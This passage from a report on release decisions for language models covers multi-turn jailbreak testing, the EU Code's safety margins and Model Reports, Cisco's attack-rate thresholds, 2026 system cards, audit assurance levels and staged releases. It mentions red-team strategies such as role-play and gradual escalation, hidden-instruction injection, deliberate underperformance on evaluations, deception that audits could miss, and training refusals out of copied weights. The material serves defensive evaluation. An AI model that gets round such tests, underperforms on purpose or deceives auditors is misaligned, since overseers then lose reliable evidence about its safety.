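| Ordinary and harmless conversations pass, but the attacker succeeds on 5 to 15 medicines | Release only to customers with an account, without the refill tool and with a daily message limit |
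| Anything worse | Delay, fix, and test again with new conversations |
| Any reply that recommends a dangerous dose | Delay until a pharmacist has reviewed the cause, whatever the other counts |

The second row describes a different product from the one the pharmacy tested, so that product needs its own short test before release, with the attacker working under the message limit.

The pharmacy has to write all this down before the first test conversation. If the gate allows four successes and the attacker gets six, people who want to launch will find reasons why two of the six don't count. Anthropic objects to rules of this kind on the grounds that nobody can specify the right evaluations far ahead. That objection is fair for a threshold several years away but much weaker for a test that starts next week. A gate can allow exceptions, as long as a named person signs each one and records the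 reason.

Passing a weak test means little, so the pharmacy's file should show that the same attacker made a model with known weaknesses fail, that the judge agreed with the pharmacist on a sample, and that the chatbot failed about as often when the testers told it about the test as when they didn't.

### The EU Code's safety margin

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to leave a safety margin between their results and the risk limit they have set. The margin must account for three kinds of uncertainty. The risk may grow after the assessment, for example because the model's capabilities improve. The assessment may be wrong, which is more likely if testers drew out too little of what the model can do or if similar assessments have been inaccurate before. The safeguards may also fail if people get around them or switch them off.

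The Code requires a margin appropriate for the risk but gives no figure. The pharmacy can work one out for its judge. If the judge catches only 73% of real failures, the upper bound for four successes in 100 has to be divided by 0.73, which raises it from about 8.9% to 12.2%, over the 10% limit. The gate then has to allow at most two successes instead of four.

A wider margin can also cause filters to block some harmless requests. Anthropic accepted this drawback when it chose a wider margin for the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1 because the model had become more capable, and it worked on making the filters more precise.

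If the risk is unacceptable, or the signatory can foresee that it soon will be, the signatory may not proceed with developing, using or selling the model. It may also have to withdraw or recall a model that is already on the market. One way to satisfy the Code's rules on responsibility is to put a senior executive in charge of monitoring risk and keep that person out of research and product development, so that the person checking the evidence is not also pushing for a launch.

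### The Model Report and when it lapses

Before release, the developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the safety margins, and explain how the developer reached its decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. It also compares the risk under safeguards with the risk from the fully elicited model to show how much the safeguards reduce it. For every relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five input and output samples, selected at random so that the developer can't choose flattering ones.

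The AI Office gets access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it has an interim version and considers the company to be acting in good faith. It does not approve the report in advance, so it can challenge a release but will rarely have time to prevent one.

The developer's most useful duty for multi-turn testing is to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. A developer that tested conversations of up to 40 turns and inputs of up to 200,000 tokens could write that its justification no longer holds if the product accepts longer inputs or if more than a small share of users pass 40 turns. The pharmacy could also list a change of model by its supplier and a published attack that its testers never tried.

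If one of those conditions is met, the developer must update the report. New tools, more computing power per answer, serious incidents and better evaluation methods can also be grounds for an update. If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. The list is more useful when it is specific, because it would be hard to show that a company had ignored a condition as vague as "if the risk changes materially".

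### What a report should contain

The Code asks how a developer ran, scored and elicited each evaluation, but it doesn't prescribe the details of a conversation. Anyone judging a multi-turn or long-context result needs at least these:

| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Configuration tested | A result for the bare model may not apply to the product, or to the same model with reasoning off |
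| Turn cap | A model can look safe because the test stopped before it gave way |
| Retries, and whether refusals stayed in the history | Deleting a refusal gives the attacker an advantage that most customers don't have |
| Restarts | If one attempt works 5% of the time, ten independent ones work 40% of the time |
| Context lengths | Short inputs reveal nothing about a 300-page upload |
| Attacker type, skill and hours | A low success rate may only mean a weak attacker |
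| Judge, and its agreement with humans | Two judges can give the same conversations very different rates |
| Failures by category and severity | An average can hide one topic that nearly always fails, or one lethal answer |
| Intervals, with the number of independent items | No failures in 100 conversations and none in 10,000 both appear as 0% |
| Needless refusals | A chatbot that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate |
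| What the testers did not test | Readers tend to take silence for a pass |

Most of these items take a sentence each, because the testers already had to settle them. The last one is harder, because companies seldom volunteer the gaps in their testing. The pharmacy might write that it tested only in English, with no simulated customers under 18 and no conversations longer than 20 turns.

Developers should also report how many times they ran the test before the system passed, since repeated runs raise the chance of a lucky pass. They should include a few complete transcripts, chosen at random, so that readers can check whether the attacker was still trying at turn 15 and whether they agree with the judge.

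Developers' concern that such a report helps attackers is a good reason to withhold prompts and descriptions of unfixed weaknesses, but not turn caps or kappas, which are no use to them. Under the Code, the AI Office already gets the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires, while the public summary can leave out whatever would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

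### Cisco's three rules

Few organisations have proposed specific numbers for release decisions, but Cisco's 15-model comparison ends with three rules, two of which set thresholds. Cisco suggests publishing the attack success rate for each family of multi-turn strategy with every release, considering a hold if any of the weakest areas gets more than three percentage points worse, and reviewing by hand any model whose single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates differ by more than 15 points. The rules shouldn't be dismissed because Cisco sells AI security products, but their arithmetic should be checked, since Cisco gains when buyers conclude that models need more testing and outside protection.

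There is a strong case for publishing results by attack strategy, because a buyer who sees only the overall rate can't tell which approach to guard against. Average success rates across all 15 models varied modestly, from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. Within each strategy family, though, the most and least exposed models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart. However, with about 466 attacks per model, each family gets roughly 90, so a measured rate of 20% has a margin of error of at least eight points. Cisco itself left out a sixth family because it had too few attacks per model. A developer that publishes results by strategy needs several hundred conversations per family.

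The three-point rule is too tight for single templates and content types, as the section on released systems showed. It also takes all the weakest areas it monitors from the single-prompt test, even though Cisco's main finding is that single-prompt results don't predict what happens in conversation. A model could therefore get 20 points worse in long conversations and still pass. And because the rule applies only to changes, a template that succeeds 37% of the time can keep succeeding at that rate through every release.

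Cisco gives no derivation for the 15-point threshold, which has no known connection to harm, and its data suggest that the number depends heavily on which models were tested. Five models did worse in conversation by more than 15 points, and the smallest of those gaps was 18.8 points, for GPT-5.2. The largest gap below the threshold was at most 14.0 points, for Claude Opus 4.6. Any threshold between those two figures would have flagged the same five models, so 15 falls in a natural break in this group.

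The break is not very secure either. The margin of error on each multi-turn rate is about five or six points after correcting for attacks that share a conversation, so GPT-5.2 could belong below the line and Opus 4.6 above it.

In Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models, the average gap was 51 points, so the threshold would probably have sent most of the models to review without indicating which to review first. Part of that larger gap comes from counting successes per conversation instead of per attack. A fixed threshold is therefore meaningful only for developers who count successes the same way.

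Even with a better number, the gap between single-prompt and multi-turn attack success rates doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Nova 2 Lite gets flagged although it had the lowest multi-turn rate of any model tested, while Claude Opus 4.5 does not, although attacks on it succeeded five times as often in conversation as with single prompts. A model that failed 70% of the time in both tests would not be flagged either. The rule is useful for prompting reviewers to ask why the two tests disagree, but a limit on the multi-turn rate itself, set according to the harm in question, would work better as a release gate.

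Cisco's report would also score poorly on the list above. It leaves out the turn cap, reuses success labels from Cisco's existing data without judging them again, and gives no figure for agreement between human graders.

### Reading the 2026 system cards

System cards are the documents that developers publish about a model's tests around the time of its release. They have grown enormously. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counts 217 pages in Google's safety report for that model, beside a separate model card of 14. Length has not made the results easy to use. These are some of the headline results from cards and announcements in the second half of 2026:

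| Result | What a reader needs in order to interpret it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: in multi-turn testing, Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 | Both models' rates, and how many conversations lie behind them |
| Anthropic: no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 | Who searched, for how many hours, and with what access |
| OpenAI: Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks | Whether an attacker could continue after a refusal |
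| Google: Argon's red-team results met the required launch thresholds | The thresholds, and how far the results were from them |
| Google: Carbon resisted every attack in a test of hidden instructions | The number of attacks, and the length of the documents |

The Anthropic result on multi-turn testing comes from the summary at the front of the Mythos 5.1 card. The same summary reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 reports that behaviour over several turns was in line with Opus 4.8, but that answers were longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm. A new multi-turn test on elections produced fewer failed and borderline responses, so the company uses at least two grades of severity.

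Both cards compare a model with its predecessor. This is a reasonable way to spot a regression, but a reader who hasn't seen the older model's rate can't tell how safe either model is.

In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for forbidden hacking help, the refusal rate rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra, so the share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. If those rates are for single attempts, an attacker with ten independent tries against Astra would still have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. If they already account for retries, the result is far more impressive. The refusal rate also doesn't measure OpenAI's other defences, which include filters and later detection of misuse.

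Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to the alignment section that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings." It also clarified which of its tests it had built after training. The correction appears in a dated change log, which the EU Code requires for updated Model Reports and which other developers could easily adopt.

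The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers much of what a careful reader would want. The part on chemical and biological weapons, for example, has separate sections on threat modelling, independent outside testing, and evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Mowshowitz still found the report frustrating, because he often could not tell what a score meant. He also noticed that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. Fixing the reference model in advance, as with the gate, would prevent that.

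*Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that attackers who hid instructions in material the model read succeeded 0.7% of the time against Argon and never against its successor, Carbon. That gap could be chance if the test had a few hundred attacks, but not if it had several thousand.

None of these headline results includes a failure rate for long contexts. A buyer who wants to give one of these models a 200,000-token manual still has to run the paired test.

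### Who checks the evidence

Everything in a system card comes from the company that wants to sell the model or from evaluators it chose. The Help Net Security report on Mythos 5.2 lists three outside organisations that tested the model before release: the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design. The strength of their testing as evidence depends on what they could see.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed such arrangements as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Assessments were one-off snapshots, although companies kept updating their systems, and some system cards did not even name the outsiders who had done the testing. To make the differences visible, the team proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

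| Level | What the auditor gets | What could still go unnoticed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, several versions of one system through an API, some internal information | Differences between company documents and actual practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months, partial access to model internals, decision records, interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, or deliberate fraud | $1 million or more |
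| 3, high | Years, full access to models, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures loose and very uncertain. They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026. With heavy investment, they thought level 3 might be feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from a larger market for audits.

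The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for a release gate. A level 1 auditor can look for dangerous abilities and broken safeguards, but largely accepts the company's account of its decisions. A level 2 auditor reruns some of the company's evaluations, reads the records of the decision and can confirm that the company followed its gate. The auditor can also detect whether the company published only its best results, and checks that the audited model is the one customers are using.

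Even the cheapest audit costs at least five times as much as the entire test plan for the frontier model in the previous section, which comes to about $54,000. Buying one makes no sense for the pharmacy, which should ask its supplier for the audit of the underlying model and spend its own money on the dosing rule. An audit of the model would not cover that rule. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor correctly assesses one component but misjudges the whole system. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of an agent with tools.

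Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work almost as staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, announced employee-like access for six people from METR and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

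Access of this kind lets evaluators see what happens between releases, including tests the company ran but never published. However, the company may still limit what evaluators can disclose. In its November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason may be sound, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement without seeing that evidence.

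The EU Code limits how far a developer can restrict evaluators who study a model after its release. If they follow the developer's disclosure procedure, the developer can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, except in rare cases, such as when publication would increase the risk. It also can't retaliate against them or train its models on their tests without permission. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators, and publish a redacted version. Evaluators could add one sentence, without revealing company secrets, on whether the redacted evidence makes the picture better or worse than the published part suggests.

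### Releasing with restrictions

A developer can still release a model that fails its gate by limiting who gets it, what it may do, or how quickly access expands, and then making a narrower claim that the evidence supports.

Anthropic restricts access by user and by function. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, the version with stricter safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Help Net Security reports that enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity programme can still use Mythos 5.2 inside a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. The evidence needed to support a release depends on who has access. For Fable, the main evidence is how well the filters hold up against anyone on the internet. For Mythos, it is the quality of the vetting, which multi-turn tests do not measure.

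Restrictions can also depend on an account's behaviour. OpenAI handles accounts that it assesses as higher-risk more conservatively. Testers therefore need to know which kind of account they have, since a new account gets the protections an attacker would face first, while an account that has already sent 40 suspicious messages may face stricter ones.

Google is releasing Gemini 4 Carbon in stages, first to some cyber defenders and then to trusted partners, and plans to use their feedback to refine the safeguards before a wider release. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reports that Google released Argon the same way and that it is now available in the Gemini app and in search.

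A limited release stage can produce evidence that pre-release tests can't, because its users are real. Suppose a pharmacy chain opens its chatbot in ten branches and gets 3,000 conversations in the first ten days. If a judge that misses very few serious failures reads them all and finds none, the rate of such failures in those branches is probably below 0.1%. A national launch with 30,000 conversations a day could still produce up to 30 serious failures a day, so the chain may want a second, larger stage.

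Early users are usually friendlier than later ones, and vetted cyber defenders have little reason to attack the safeguards the way a criminal would. A first stage with few incidents therefore provides a lot of evidence about accidents but very little about misuse, so red-teaming has to continue while the stage runs. Each stage also needs its own criteria for expanding access, including a minimum number of conversations and a result that would stop the expansion. Otherwise the model moves to the next group just because time has passed.

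A staged release depends on being able to withdraw the system. The EU Code's examples of safeguards include not offering a model's weights for download at first. A company can switch off a chatbot, but it can't recall weights that people have copied, and anyone who has them can train the refusals away. Before publishing weights, a developer therefore needs the evidence for its widest release. The pharmacy's case is easier, but it should keep its old chatbot or telephone line running during the trial, so that it can withdraw the new chatbot within an hour and customers can still get answers.
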